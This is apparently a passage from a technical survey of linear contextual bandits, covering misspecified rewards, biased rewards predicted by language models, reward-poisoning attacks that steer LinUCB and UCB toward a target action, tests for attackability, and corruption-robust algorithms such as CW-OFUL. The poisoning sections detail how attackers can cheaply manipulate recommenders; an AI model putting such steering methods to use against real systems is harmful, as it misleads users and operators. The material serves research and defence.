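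| Rounds T | d√T | ε√d·T for ε = 0.01 | Level ε at which the terms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 320 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 0.0032 |
| 10,000,000 | 32,000 | 320,000 | 0.001 |

A bias of 0.01 hardly matters in a trial of 10,000 rounds but accounts for most of the bound after a million. At 100,000 rounds, the crossover in the full bound occurs at a larger bias, ε = 0.035, because β = 11.1 includes a logarithmic factor that the extra width of ε√T does not.

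A bias in every round is harmless if it shrinks quickly enough as the planned number of rounds, T, grows. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* uses this fact. Its method for contexts that depend on earlier ones gives a standard linear bandit algorithm slightly biased rewards. The bias in each round is at most a constant times T^(−c) with c > 1, so the total over all T rounds goes to zero as T grows.

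With λ = 1, the bias term grows like T√log T, which eventually exceeds the largest regret possible. Vial and colleagues prevent this by setting λ = 1 + Tε². The ratio T/(dλ) is then at most 1/(dε²), so the logarithm in the bias term stops growing. For ten features and ε = 0.01, it never exceeds 6.9. But the stronger penalty also pulls the estimate further towards zero, so the width has to grow by about 2ε√T instead of ε√T. In this example, the doubled width outweighs the smaller logarithm until about ten trillion rounds, so the improvement in the bound is only of theoretical interest.

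The more practical effect of a larger λ is to reduce early exploration. With ten million rounds, ε = 0.01 and λ = 1, the extra width is 32. If the actions have separate parameters, LinUCB has to choose each action about 1,000 times before the part of its bonus due to this width falls to 1. With λ = 1 + Tε², the corresponding part starts at about 2.

### One unusual action among many

A bound in terms of ε is not useful when a single action is far from the linear model. Ghosh and colleagues proved that every algorithm with regret of order d√T on all linear problems has regret linear in T on some problem where only one action deviates from the model.

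Their proof starts with a perfectly linear problem that has about √T actions. Suppose there are T = 1,000,000 rounds, d = 10 features and 1,000 wrong actions, and each wrong choice adds about 1 to the regret. If the algorithm's expected regret is at most d√T = 10,000, it makes at most about 10,000 wrong choices on average, so there is at least one wrong action, x, that it chooses no more than about 10 times on average. By Markov's inequality, it chooses x more than 30 times in at most about a third of runs, and its regret exceeds 30,000 in at most a third. So in at least about a third of runs, it chooses x at most 30 times and its regret is at most 30,000.

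If the reward of x is raised until x is the best action, only the rewards from x change, and in the runs just described the algorithm observes at most 30 of them. The probability of those runs therefore falls by at most a factor that doesn't depend on T. In those runs, the algorithm still chooses the previous best action in about 970,000 of the million rounds and loses a fixed amount each time. For larger T, the number of actions grows with √T, so the limit of 10 choices on average stays the same, and the expected regret grows in proportion to T. The proof doesn't show that this failure is likely, since 30 observations can reduce the probability by a very large factor.

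The algorithm fails because it uses the linear model to rule out most actions after little or no direct testing, which is also why it normally does well. The standard UCB algorithm without features tests every action, and its regret on this problem is of order √(KT), or about 32,000.

The raised reward in this proof is real, as when a news story is popular for reasons the features do not capture. If someone had instead falsified the rewards of x, ignoring x would be correct. The observed rewards are the same in both situations, so no algorithm can do well in both.

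Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing for linearity first. Their algorithm samples d + 1 actions several times each, fits a linear model to d of them, and predicts the reward of the last one. It continues with OFUL if the prediction agrees with the observations and switches to UCB otherwise. They tried it on search ratings from Yahoo! with 500 groups of results as actions and 50 features. The average rating was 1.13 and the linear model was off by 0.15 on average. With 70 samples per action, the test took 3,570 rounds and correctly switched to UCB, which had much lower regret than OFUL. With only 10 samples per action, it wrongly stayed with OFUL. The test also misses a single unusual action unless it samples that action.

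### Biases that do little harm

The worst cases above require the bias to be large compared with the gaps between actions, or to have an unfavourable pattern. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the best action beats every worse one by at least Δ in every round. It proves that if ε is below about Δ/√d, regret can stay below a fixed limit of order d²/Δ with high probability, however long the run. It also shows that above that level, up to logarithmic factors, the problem can be too hard to learn efficiently.

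DS-OFUL works like LinUCB but updates its estimate only in rounds where the chosen action's uncertainty √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is above a threshold of order Δ/√d. An argument like the elliptical potential lemma shows that there are at most order d²/Δ² such rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Bias adds ε times the square root of the number of rounds used to the confidence width, which is at most of order εd/Δ instead of ε√T. When ε is below Δ/√d, this addition is at most √d, the order of β itself. In the skipped rounds, the uncertainty is so small that any loss must be below Δ, and therefore zero.

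DS-OFUL must be given Δ, but Zhang and colleagues show that SupLinUCB achieves a bound of the same order without it. The constants in the DS-OFUL theorem make its limit on ε far smaller than Δ/√d. With ten features, Δ = 0.1, noise with R = 1, and δ = 0.01, Δ/√d is about 0.03, but the theorem requires ε to be below roughly 0.00005.

Another favourable case is a bias that is small for good actions and larger for bad ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, require each action's bias to be at most a fraction ρ of its shortfall from the best action. The best action then has no bias and remains the best. They prove that LinUCB has regret of order √T, ignoring logarithms, if ρ is at most of order 1/(d√log T). For an algorithm that discards bad actions in phases, ρ can be of order 1/√d, regardless of T.

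If LinUCB has regret rₛ in round s, the reward it observes in that round is off by at most ρrₛ, so low-regret rounds have little bias. Suppose its width is 2β and biases have so far added at most β to the error of the estimate. The optimism argument then gives rₜ ≤ 4β√q/(1 − ρ), where q is xᵀV⁻¹x for the chosen action. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the squares of these regrets by 16β²L/(1 − ρ)², where L = 2d log(1 + T/(dλ)). The biases have therefore added at most 4ρβ√L/(1 − ρ) to the error, which is still no more than β if ρ ≤ 1/(1 + 4√L). By induction, θ* stays inside the ellipsoid in every round.

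With the bound √(Σ cₛ²) from the previous section, this version of the argument allows ρ to be of order 1/√(d log T), somewhat larger than in the published theorem for LinUCB. With ten features and 100,000 rounds, L is 184 and ρ can be up to 0.018. An action that is 0.5 worse than the best can then have a bias of up to 0.009, which is still small. The best action must have no bias at all, and it is hard to see why a faulty sensor would meet that condition.

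*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) describes problems in which LinUCB finds the best action even though its reward estimates are badly wrong. In one example, two actions have single features of 3 and 1 and rewards of 20 and 18. Fitting the first reward exactly requires a weight of 6.7, and fitting the second requires 18. However often the learner has chosen each action, least squares gives a weight between these two. Every such weight is positive, so the first action, which is the better one, always has the higher estimated reward. The best linear fit is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2 between the actions' rewards.

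With d features, the test takes every set of d actions with linearly independent feature vectors and finds the parameter that fits their rewards exactly. If each of these parameters ranks the best action first, so does every weighted average of them, and a least-squares estimate is always such an average. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that unmodified LinUCB then has regret of order √T. When rewards are biased, the parameters are fitted to the observed rewards, and each must still rank the truly best action first. An operator can't run the test in advance because it requires the expected rewards of all actions. With 20 actions and six features, it also involves up to 38,760 sets.

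### Whether LinUCB settles on a single policy

LinUCB converges to the same wrong policy in every run when the bias is linear, but it may not do so when the model is misspecified. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, ran LinUCB 2,500 times, for 10,000 rounds each, on a problem with two actions. The context is a single number, either −4 or 1 with equal probability. In both contexts, the first action earns 1/2 on average and the second earns 1/12, so the first is always best. LinUCB fits each action's reward as a slope times the context, without a constant feature, and chooses each action at least 1% of the time.

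The runs split into two groups with different estimates and choices because the data LinUCB collects depend on its policy. The table shows what least squares predicts after a long run of each policy. These predictions include data from the 1% of choices that are exploratory, which are the only data on the second action in the last row.

| Policy followed so far | Predictions at −4 (first, second action) | Predictions at 1 (first, second action) |
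|---|---|---|
| First action at −4, second at 1 | 0.50, −0.28 | −0.12, 0.07 |
| Second action at −4, first at 1 | −1.65, 0.08 | 0.41, −0.02 |
| First action in both contexts | 0.35, 0.06 | −0.09, −0.01 |

In the first two rows, the predictions favour the same choices that produced them, so LinUCB keeps making those choices. The two policies are opposites, and each picks the wrong action half the time, losing an average of about 0.21 in reward per round. LinUCB switches away from the correct policy, in the last row, because the data from that policy make the second action look slightly better at 1. Adding a constant feature would make both rewards exactly linear and remove the problem.

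Guo and Xu are mainly concerned with experiments. If LinUCB assigns the treatments, repeating the same experiment can lead to the opposite recommendation. In their simulations, an estimator used to analyse such data was also far from normally distributed, although it was close to normal with random assignment. The usual confidence intervals are therefore invalid when LinUCB assigns the treatments.

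A policy provably converges if the statistics it relies on converge and the policy varies continuously with them near their limit. LinUCB violates the second condition when two actions have almost equal scores, because a tiny change in the estimates can switch its choice from one action to the other. A rule that changes the probability of each action gradually is more stable. However, a policy can converge and still be wrong, as the linear bias example shows.

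### Rewards predicted by language models

Large language models can supply rewards when real feedback is scarce, but their scores may be biased in every round. One test problem in *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) uses a language model to judge film recommendations, with instructions that favour comedies. For a film with a comic description, "Serve" should earn 2, "Recommend" 1 and "Do Not Recommend" 0. For any other film, only "Do Not Recommend" should earn a reward. The judge's score is the only reward, so regret calculated from it measures how well a learner does by the judge's scoring. If the judge consistently overrated films with certain features, a learner with low regret would overrate them too.

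A learner can correct such a bias if it also observes some true rewards. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that decides which of K language models should answer each query. After each choice, the learner observes the true reward of the chosen model and predicted rewards for m related ones. The paper assumes that the predictions for each model are off by a fixed amount, plus an error of at most εₙ that averages zero.

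The learner could not detect the fixed part of the bias from the predictions alone, just as it could not detect any linear bias. The algorithm CABS-C estimates this part as the average difference between a model's predicted rewards and the learner's own estimates for that model, and subtracts it. The learner's estimates come partly from the same predictions, so it also needs real rewards as a reference. The analysis therefore requires the learner to choose every model with at least some minimum probability.

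Ignoring logarithms in the second term, the regret bound for CABS-C is of order

√( dKT log(T/d) / (m + 1) ) + εₙ √( TK² / (m + 1) ).

Without predictions, only the first term would remain, and it would not be divided by m + 1. Predictions for four other models shrink the first term by a factor of about 2.2. The second term grows only like √T because the remaining errors average to zero. If a predictor consistently overrated one model on legal questions and underrated it on medical ones, subtracting a fixed amount would not remove the error, and a loss proportional to T could return.

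As a safeguard, Sridhar and colleagues propose a second algorithm, CABS-D, which also runs a learner that uses only true rewards and adaptively combines the two learners. Its regret is of the same order as the better learner's. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* reports that such protection is necessary. A language model predicted the rewards of actions the learner had not chosen, and with a poorly worded prompt, regret was higher than without the language model. The paper proposes weighting the predictions by how well calibrated they are and reducing their weight as real rewards accumulate.

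## When someone alters rewards to promote one action

In reward poisoning, an attacker alters observed rewards to steer the learner towards a chosen action, called the target. A seller might do this to get one product recommended more often. An attacker who sees each choice before deciding whether to alter its reward can do as much harm as a bias in every round, with a far smaller corruption total C.

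### Why a learner with low regret is cheap to steer

In the noise-free running example, θ* = (0.5, 0.6) and λ = β = 1, and A = (1, 0) earns 0.5 while B = (0.6, 0.8) earns 0.78. An attacker who wants LinUCB to choose A lowers B's observed reward from 0.78 to 0.22 whenever LinUCB chooses B. The observed rewards then fit the parameter (0.5, −0.1) exactly, and A appears better by 0.28. In 100,000 rounds, LinUCB chooses B only 12 times. The attacker changes those 12 rewards by 0.56 each, so C is 6.7, but LinUCB's true regret is about 28,000.

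The attacker has to alter few rewards because LinUCB has low regret. Once B looks worse than A, LinUCB seldom chooses B, and the attacker alters rewards only in the rounds when it does. Raising A's reward above B's instead would take a far larger total change. The attacker wants LinUCB to choose A in almost every round, so the attack would have to add more than 0.28 to the reward in almost every round, or about 28,000 in total.

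Suppose an attacker alters only the rewards of actions other than the target, so that the target is better than each of them by at least Δ. If the learner's regret measured on the altered rewards is R, it chooses other actions at most R/Δ times. If each change is at most M, the total corruption is at most MR/Δ, which is sublinear whenever R is. Jun, Ma and colleagues made this argument for bandits without features in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), and it holds for any learner with sublinear regret.

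Researchers therefore call an attack successful if the learner chooses the target in all but o(T) rounds and C is o(T), where o(T) means a quantity that grows more slowly than T. If the target is worse than the best action by a fixed amount, a successful attack makes the true regret grow in proportion to T, while the average corruption per round goes to zero.

### How small the total can be

For UCB, the algorithm without features, Jun and colleagues proved that C of order log T is enough, even if the attacker does not know any action's expected reward. An attacker who knows T in advance needs only order √log T, because one very large change per action can outweigh all the exploration UCB will do later. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, proved that steering UCB always takes C of at least order √log T, and came close to that bound without knowing T. Steering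 the ε-greedy algorithm takes a larger C, of order log T if its exploration rate falls as 1/t, because it keeps trying every action at random and the attacker has to keep altering the results.

Attacks that change rewards so little in total depend on individual changes that most real systems would not accept. After an action has been chosen once, its exploration bonus in Zuo's version of UCB is 3σ√log T, where σ is the size of the noise. With σ = 1/2 and a million rounds, that is 5.6, whereas a false click changes a reward by only 1. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker can make unlimited changes and intervene in every round.

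In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions. Their attacker can only add fake records before UCB goes live, and each record must contain a valid reward, such as a click or a star rating. If the target's true reward is well above the lowest possible value, the attacker needs on the order of K log T fake records, where K is the number of actions, to make UCB choose the target in every later round with high probability.

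If the target's true reward is close to the lowest possible value, the attacker cannot make the other actions look much worse, since no valid reward is lower. The attacker then also has to raise the target's average, by an amount of order (K log T/T)^(1/3). About T genuine rewards will dilute the fake ones, so the number of fake records needed is about T times that amount, or order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). With ten articles, a million rounds and σ = 1/2, the main term in that number is about 124,000 for an article that almost nobody clicks on, compared with about 3,000 for one with a click rate of 0.3. Of the 124,000, about two thirds favour the target. The argument that raising the target's rewards is wasteful therefore assumes enough room to lower the others.

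### LinUCB with separate parameters

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) extends these results to LinUCB with a separate parameter for each action. The attacker must now get the target article chosen for every visitor, whatever their features. This is possible because the attacker can lower the estimate for each of the other articles separately.

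If every true expected reward is above 0 and at most 1, an attacker can make the target action look best to every visitor by altering the rewards of all other actions so that they average zero. The attacker can do this without knowing the parameters. No expected reward changes by more than 1, so the total change to the rewards is roughly proportional to the number of altered rounds. The altered rewards still follow a linear model, in which the parameters of all other actions are zero, so this is another undetectable linear bias.

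The proof requires only that the learner have sublinear regret. For LinUCB, dividing the regret bound for problems with one clearly best action by Δ, here the smallest expected reward of the target for any visitor, shows that the learner chooses each other action at most order d² log²T/Δ² times. Garcelon and colleagues describe the total change to the rewards as logarithmic, although their bound for LinUCB also contains the square of a logarithm. The dependence on Δ can matter more in practice, since 1/Δ² is 10,000 if the target's lowest click probability for any visitor is 0.01.

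If the rewards were unbounded, the attacker would have to base its changes on the rewards that come in. The learner would then face a problem that changes over time, and its regret guarantee would no longer apply. For this case, Garcelon and colleagues describe an attack specific to LinUCB, and they state that its total change to the rewards is of order log T.

They tested attacks on 40 synthetic problems with ten actions and 30 features, running each algorithm for a million rounds on each problem. They also used real ratings of 40 jokes from Jester and 3,794 films from MovieLens. The "fixed" attack makes the rewards of every action except the target average zero. The "adaptive" attack bases its changes on estimates for each action from the data so far. The table shows how often two of the algorithms chose the target. Linear Thompson sampling uses the same regression as LinUCB but explores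 at random.

| Algorithm and attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no attack | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| LinUCB, fixed | 99.6% | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| LinUCB, adaptive | 99.6% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| Thompson sampling, fixed | 97.8% | 78.5% | 84.6% |
| Thompson sampling, adaptive | 99.9% | 97.7% | 99.0% |

They also attacked ε-greedy and Exp4, an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary chooses. Across all four algorithms, the share was at least about 97.8% on the synthetic problems and averaged about 94% on the real datasets. They reported more than 77% in the worst case, Thompson sampling on Jester. Exp4 chose the target at least 93% of the time, so its design for adversarial rewards offered little protection. Exp4's guarantee compares its performance with that of the best policy for the rewards it observes, and after the attack that policy is to choose the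 target.

In some of these problems, a million rounds is too few for the share of altered rewards to become small. Under the fixed attack, LinUCB tried each of the other jokes about 3,500 times on average, so the attacker had to alter nearly 14% of all rewards. That share should fall in longer runs, but an attack whose total corruption grows sublinearly can still require a lot of it over the period that matters to the attacker.

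### How a shared parameter can block the attack

A shared parameter links the estimates for different actions, which can make cheap steering impossible, as Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, showed with three actions that are available in every round:

| Action | True reward with θ* = (1, 1) | Predicted reward with θ̂ = (a, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the target | 1 | 1 |
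| (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + a |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − a |

Suppose an attack with o(T) cost made LinUCB choose the target in almost every round. The target's many genuine rewards would then outweigh the false ones, so LinUCB's estimate of the second weight would be close to 1. The attacker could influence the first weight, a, but the predicted rewards of the other two actions add up to 4 for any value of a. At least one is therefore 2 or more, which is higher than the target's 1. LinUCB would choose that action instead, so the attack cannot succeed.

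Without the third action, the attack can succeed. The parameter (−2, 1) keeps the target's reward at its true value of 1 but makes the reward of (1, 2) equal to 0. The attacker has to lower the reward of (1, 2) by 3 each time LinUCB chooses it, which happens in only o(T) rounds.

### A test for whether cheap steering is possible

Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. Write x† for the target's vector and S for the limit on the length of the parameter, which they set to 1. The test looks for an altered parameter θ′ that makes the margin m as large as possible:

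maximise m over θ′ and m, subject to

x†·θ′ = x†·θ*,

x†·θ′ ≥ x·θ′ + m for every other action x,

‖θ′‖ ≤ S.

In words, θ′ must leave the target's expected reward unchanged, make every other action worse by at least m, and be no longer than the model allows. The problem is attackable if and only if the largest possible margin, m*, is positive. An ordinary solver for convex problems can compute it. In the three-action example, m* is −1, at a = 0. (The vectors there are longer than 1, but rescaling them does not change this conclusion.)

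If m* is positive, the general argument about low regret applies. The attacker makes the rewards of the other actions follow θ′, and any learner with sublinear regret chooses those actions at most R/m* times. The target's rewards already agree with θ′, so the attacker doesn't need to alter them when the learner chooses the target.

The converse is harder to prove. Suppose an attacker makes LinUCB choose the target in almost all T rounds by changing rewards by a total of o(T). These changes hardly affect the target's average reward, so LinUCB's estimate of that reward approaches the true value, even if the attacker alters the target's own rewards. LinUCB has chosen the other actions much less often, so their bonuses are larger than the target's. It can therefore keep choosing the target only if the target's estimated reward is higher than theirs. This makes the estimate θ̂, apart from an error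 that goes to zero, a θ′ with a margin of at least zero. If m* is negative, no such θ′ exists, so the attack is impossible.

Wang and colleagues choose λ for this proof so that the estimate never exceeds the length limit. LinUCB with an ordinary λ does not enforce that limit, so a problem that fails the test only because of the limit may still be attackable in practice. This caveat does not apply to the three-action example, because m* is negative there however long θ′ is.

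### Which problems are protected

The three-action example is safe partly because the competing vectors are longer than the target's. If all action vectors have the same length and the target's true reward is positive, the problem is attackable. One θ′ that works is the projection of θ* onto x†. Under this θ′, the target keeps its true reward, and every other action's reward is the target's multiplied by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is less than 1. The running example meets both conditions, and θ′ = (0.5, 0) gives rewards of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

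The protection also depends on the learner. Wang and colleagues call a problem attackable if an attacker can steer every learner with sublinear regret by making only small total changes to the rewards, so a problem that isn't attackable guarantees safety for only some of these learners. LinUCB is safe in the three-action example because it uses the shared model. UCB treats the actions as unrelated, and an attacker could steer it towards (0, 1) by lowering the rewards of the other two, with total changes that grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

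For the same reason, LinUCB with separate parameters has no such protection. If the target's expected reward is positive, setting all other parameters to zero satisfies the test. Wang and colleagues conclude that bandits without features are always attackable, but in their proof they lower the other rewards as far as necessary and ignore the length limit. With ten unrelated actions and a target whose reward is −0.9, the other nine rewards would have to be below −0.9, making the parameter longer than 2.8, which exceeds the limit of 1. As in the work of Zeng and colleagues, an action whose reward is near the bottom of the range is hard to promote.

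### The cost when the attacker does not know θ*

The test uses θ*, which an attacker would normally have to estimate. Any error in the estimated reward of the target makes the altered rewards slightly inconsistent with the genuine ones, which increases the total corruption the attack needs. For attackable problems, Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker who starts without knowing θ* can still steer LinUCB with total corruption of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Their bound is of order T^(4/5) for Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate total corruption of up to about √T. Over a million rounds, and ignoring constants, these totals are about 32,000 and 63,000. They are upper bounds, and Wang and colleagues leave open how much less corruption an attack could need.

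The simulations used 30 actions, ten features and 10,000 rounds, and included only problems that passed the test. LinUCB and the robust algorithm both chose the target action in most rounds. Attackers who did not know θ* changed the rewards by a larger total amount than those who did, and steering the robust algorithm took larger total changes than steering LinUCB.

*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) studies actions that combine simpler ones, such as a route made up of several roads. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for an attack to succeed with only a small total change to the rewards. It also shows that, in the same problem, such an attack can be possible for someone who knows the expected rewards but impossible for someone who doesn't.

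### Changing contexts and sequences of decisions

Wang and colleagues assume that the same actions are available in every round. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to linear Markov decision processes, where the learner takes several steps per episode and each action affects the next state, as when a robot learns to walk. The rewards and the next-state probabilities are both linear in the features. The attacker now wants the learner to follow a target policy, which specifies an action for every state.

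The extended test uses altered reward parameters that leave the target policy's rewards unchanged in every state the policy visits. It computes the largest margin by which such parameters can make the target's action lead to a higher total future reward than any other action in all of those states. If this margin is positive, the attacker can steer any learner with sublinear regret at o(T) cost, where T now counts episodes. If it is negative, no attack with o(T) cost can steer LSVI-UCB, which extends LinUCB to several steps and has no special defences. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also classify a margin of zero as safe, but their argument for that case covers only the form of alteration used in the test.

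With one step per episode and a single state, this condition is the same as Wang and colleagues' test. With one step and many states, it covers a shared-parameter bandit whose visitors differ, and it can be much harder for an attacker to meet. Suppose half of the visitors match the running example, where the target's vector is (1, 0) and the better action's is (0.6, 0.8). For the other half, the target's vector is (0, 1). θ′ must match the target's genuine rewards, which are 0.5 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. These two values fix both weights, so θ′ must equal θ*. In the first group, the better action's reward under θ′ is still 0.28 higher than the target's, so the attack fails.

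The same holds whenever the target's feature vectors for different visitors span the whole feature space. An attacker then cannot promote the target to every visitor with a small total change to the rewards, unless it is already the best action for all of them. This protection requires the actions to share a parameter. If each action has its own, the target's rewards provide no information about the other actions' parameters, however varied the visitors are.

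For attackers who do not know the environment, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove an attack cost of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and factors that do not depend on T. The theorem assumes a particular type of optimistic learner, enough varied data to estimate the effects of actions, and an attack that passes certain checks as it runs. If an attack fails these checks, the problem may still be vulnerable to a different one.

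They also tried the test on three simulated control tasks: making a two-legged robot run, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pendulum. None of these is exactly linear, so they first trained a model to find features in which each task is approximately linear, then applied the test to those features. They used 100 environments for each verdict, with up to 20,000 episodes in each. When the test predicted that the attack would succeed, the learner ended up following the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. Separate training runs sometimes produced different features and different verdicts for the same task, so a "safe" verdict applies to the learned features and does not guarantee that the original task is safe.

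## Making the estimate robust when the corruption total is known

An operator sometimes knows a limit on the corruption total C. For example, if a site accepts at most 100 votes from unverified accounts, fake accounts can change at most 100 rewards. Widening LinUCB's confidence ellipsoid by C then restores the regret guarantee but adds a term of order C√(dT) to the bound. Jiafan He and colleagues reduce this term to order dC by giving less weight to the rewards that could distort the estimate most if they were corrupted.

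### Weighting rewards by uncertainty

A false reward moves the estimate most when the learner has little other data in the same direction, which is when √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is large. CW-OFUL, short for confidence-weighted OFUL, therefore gives the reward of the chosen action x the weight

w = min(1, ρ/√(xᵀV⁻¹x)),

where ρ is a threshold and V is the design matrix before that round. The algorithm runs like LinUCB, except that it adds w·xxᵀ to V and w·rx to b, and uses a confidence width of β + ρC. The estimate θ̂ = V⁻¹b then minimises the weighted sum

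Σₛ wₛ(rₛ − xₛ·θ)² + λ‖θ‖².

He et al. set ρ = (R√d + √λ S)/C. With d = 10, C = 100 and R = S = λ = 1, ρ is about 0.042. If √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is 0.5, the reward gets a weight of 0.083 instead of 1. It gets full weight when √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is 0.042 or less.

The weight does not depend on the reward, so CW-OFUL discounts accurate rewards as well as false ones. In the example, an action of length 1 that is orthogonal to all the others gets full weight only after the learner has chosen it about 1,100 times. Plain LinUCB would reach the same level of certainty after about 580 choices.

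When C is zero, the threshold is infinite, so every weight is 1 and CW-OFUL is the same as LinUCB. The Sherman–Morrison formula works with √w·x in place of x, so an update still takes order d² operations.

### Why corruption can no longer move the estimate far

Let u be the sum of the chosen action vectors, each multiplied by its weight and its corruption. The corruption part of the error is then

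√(uᵀV⁻¹u) ≤ Σ |cₛ| wₛ √(xₛᵀV⁻¹xₛ) ≤ ρ Σ |cₛ| ≤ ρC.

The second inequality holds because V only grows, so √(xₛᵀV⁻¹xₛ) is at most its value in round s. The weight times that value is at most ρ. In the example, the limit on the corruption part falls from 100 to about 4.2.

The earlier bound on the noise part still applies. Weighted regression is ordinary regression on the vectors √w·x and rewards √w·r. The weight is at most 1 and is fixed before the reward arrives, so the noise √w·η is still R-sub-Gaussian. A width of β + ρC therefore keeps θ* inside the ellipsoid with probability at least 1 − δ. After 100,000 rounds, this width is about 15, compared with 111 for β + C.

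### Proving the regret bound

The optimism argument bounds the regret of a round by 2(β + ρC)√q, where q = xᵀV⁻¹x for the chosen action. To bound the total, we sum √q separately over rounds with full weight and rounds with reduced weight. We write L for 2d log(1 + T/(dλ)), the bound in the elliptical potential lemma.

A design matrix built from the full-weight rounds alone is no larger than V, so q in each of these rounds is at most the value that the smaller matrix would give. The lemma therefore bounds the sum of q over these rounds by L, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √q is at most √(TL).

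In a reduced-weight round, w = ρ/√q, which rearranges to √q = wq/ρ. The lemma also applies to the shortened vectors √w·x, for which it limits the sum of wq to L. The sum of √q over these rounds is therefore at most L/ρ, which grows only logarithmically with T. Together,

R(T) ≤ 2(β + ρC)( √(TL) + L/ρ ).

With the threshold above, ρC equals R√d + √λ S, which is at most of order β. Ignoring logarithms, the term with √(TL) is then of order d√T and the term with L/ρ is of order dC.

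At T = 100,000, the corruption term dC equals the clean regret d√T when C = √T, or about 316. Widening the ellipsoid by C gives a corruption term of C√(dT), which equals the clean regret when C = √d, or about 3.

The regret bounds in the next table include all constants, for ten features, ten million rounds, R = S = λ = 1 and δ = 0.01. Without corruption, the bound is 1.4 million. The column for a width of β + √C assumes that no single change to a reward exceeds 1.

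| C | Width β + C | Width β + √C | CW-OFUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 million | 1.7 million | 1.8 million |
| 100 | 11.9 million | 2.4 million | 2.0 million |
| 1,000 | vacuous | 4.7 million | 4.1 million |
| 10,000 | vacuous | 11.9 million | vacuous |

With CW-OFUL, it takes about 410 false clicks to double the clean bound, compared with 13 for a width of β + C. Its advantage over β + √C is small here, but CW-OFUL needs no limit on individual changes. In longer runs, the part of its bound that depends on C grows only logarithmically with T, while for both widened ellipsoids that part grows with √T.

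The last row is vacuous partly because the threshold ρ = (R√d + √λ S)/C is too low when C is large. Setting ρ = √(L/T) instead makes √(TL) and L/ρ equal, and the bound becomes

R(T) ≤ 4β√(TL) + 4CL.

This has the same order, and for C = 10,000 it is 13.8 million.

If the best action beats every worse one by at least Δ in every round, He and colleagues obtain regret of order d²/Δ + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors. The corruption term dC does not depend on Δ, whereas the earlier bounds of Li, Lou and Shan and of Zhao and colleagues divide C by Δ.

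### Two earlier failures, repaired

In the two-action example, a single false reward for B made unmodified LinUCB choose A about 95,000 times in 100,000 rounds, for a regret of about 26,700. The example has no noise, so R = 0, and with C = 1.56, CW-OFUL has a threshold of 1/1.56 = 0.64 and a width of 2. It chooses A about 48 times and has a regret of about 13, compared with about 22 for widening the ellipsoid by C.

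The difference is much larger in the one-dimensional example from Wei and colleagues, where no choice of width helped. Someone reverses the signs of the first 100 rewards, and all later actions have length 0.01. With R = S = λ = 1 and C = 200, ρ is 0.01, and the 100 false rewards together add about −1.25 to b instead of −100. The later actions are so short that their rewards get full weight from the start. About 12,500 accurate rewards outweigh the false ones, compared with a million for LinUCB, and total regret is about 450 instead of 20,000.

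### No algorithm can avoid a loss of order dC

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves that every algorithm, even one that knows C, has regret of order dC or more with probability at least 1/2 on some problem. The proof uses the earlier example, in which only one of d actions earns anything and the adversary hides it by reporting a reward of 0 whenever the learner picks it.

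With d = 10 and C = 100, the learner can choose at most five actions 100 or more times each in the first 500 rounds. If the good action is not among them, the learner has chosen it fewer than 100 times and has regret above 400. If the adversary picks the good action at random, this happens with probability at least 1/2.

Even without corruption, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order d√T, so CW-OFUL's bound is the best possible up to logarithms. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* shows that the same rate is achievable when an adversary also chooses a new θ* in every round and regret is measured against the best single action. The paper's algorithm limits each reward's influence by a measure of the chosen action's uncertainty, instead of dividing the reward by the probability of that action. For K actions, its regret is of order √(dT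 log K) + dC. To cover an infinite set of actions, it needs a list whose length is exponential in d, which makes that version impractical.

### Phased elimination for a fixed set of actions

If the same finite list of actions is available in every round, the learner can plan its exploration so that no direction is poorly explored. Robust Phased Elimination, by Bogunovic and colleagues, does this in phases, each about twice as long as the previous one:

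1. Compute an optimal design, which specifies how often to play each remaining action so that the estimates for all of them will be reliable.
2. Play the actions that often, without reacting to the rewards.
3. Fit a regression to the rewards from this phase alone, and drop every action whose estimate is below the highest one by more than a threshold.

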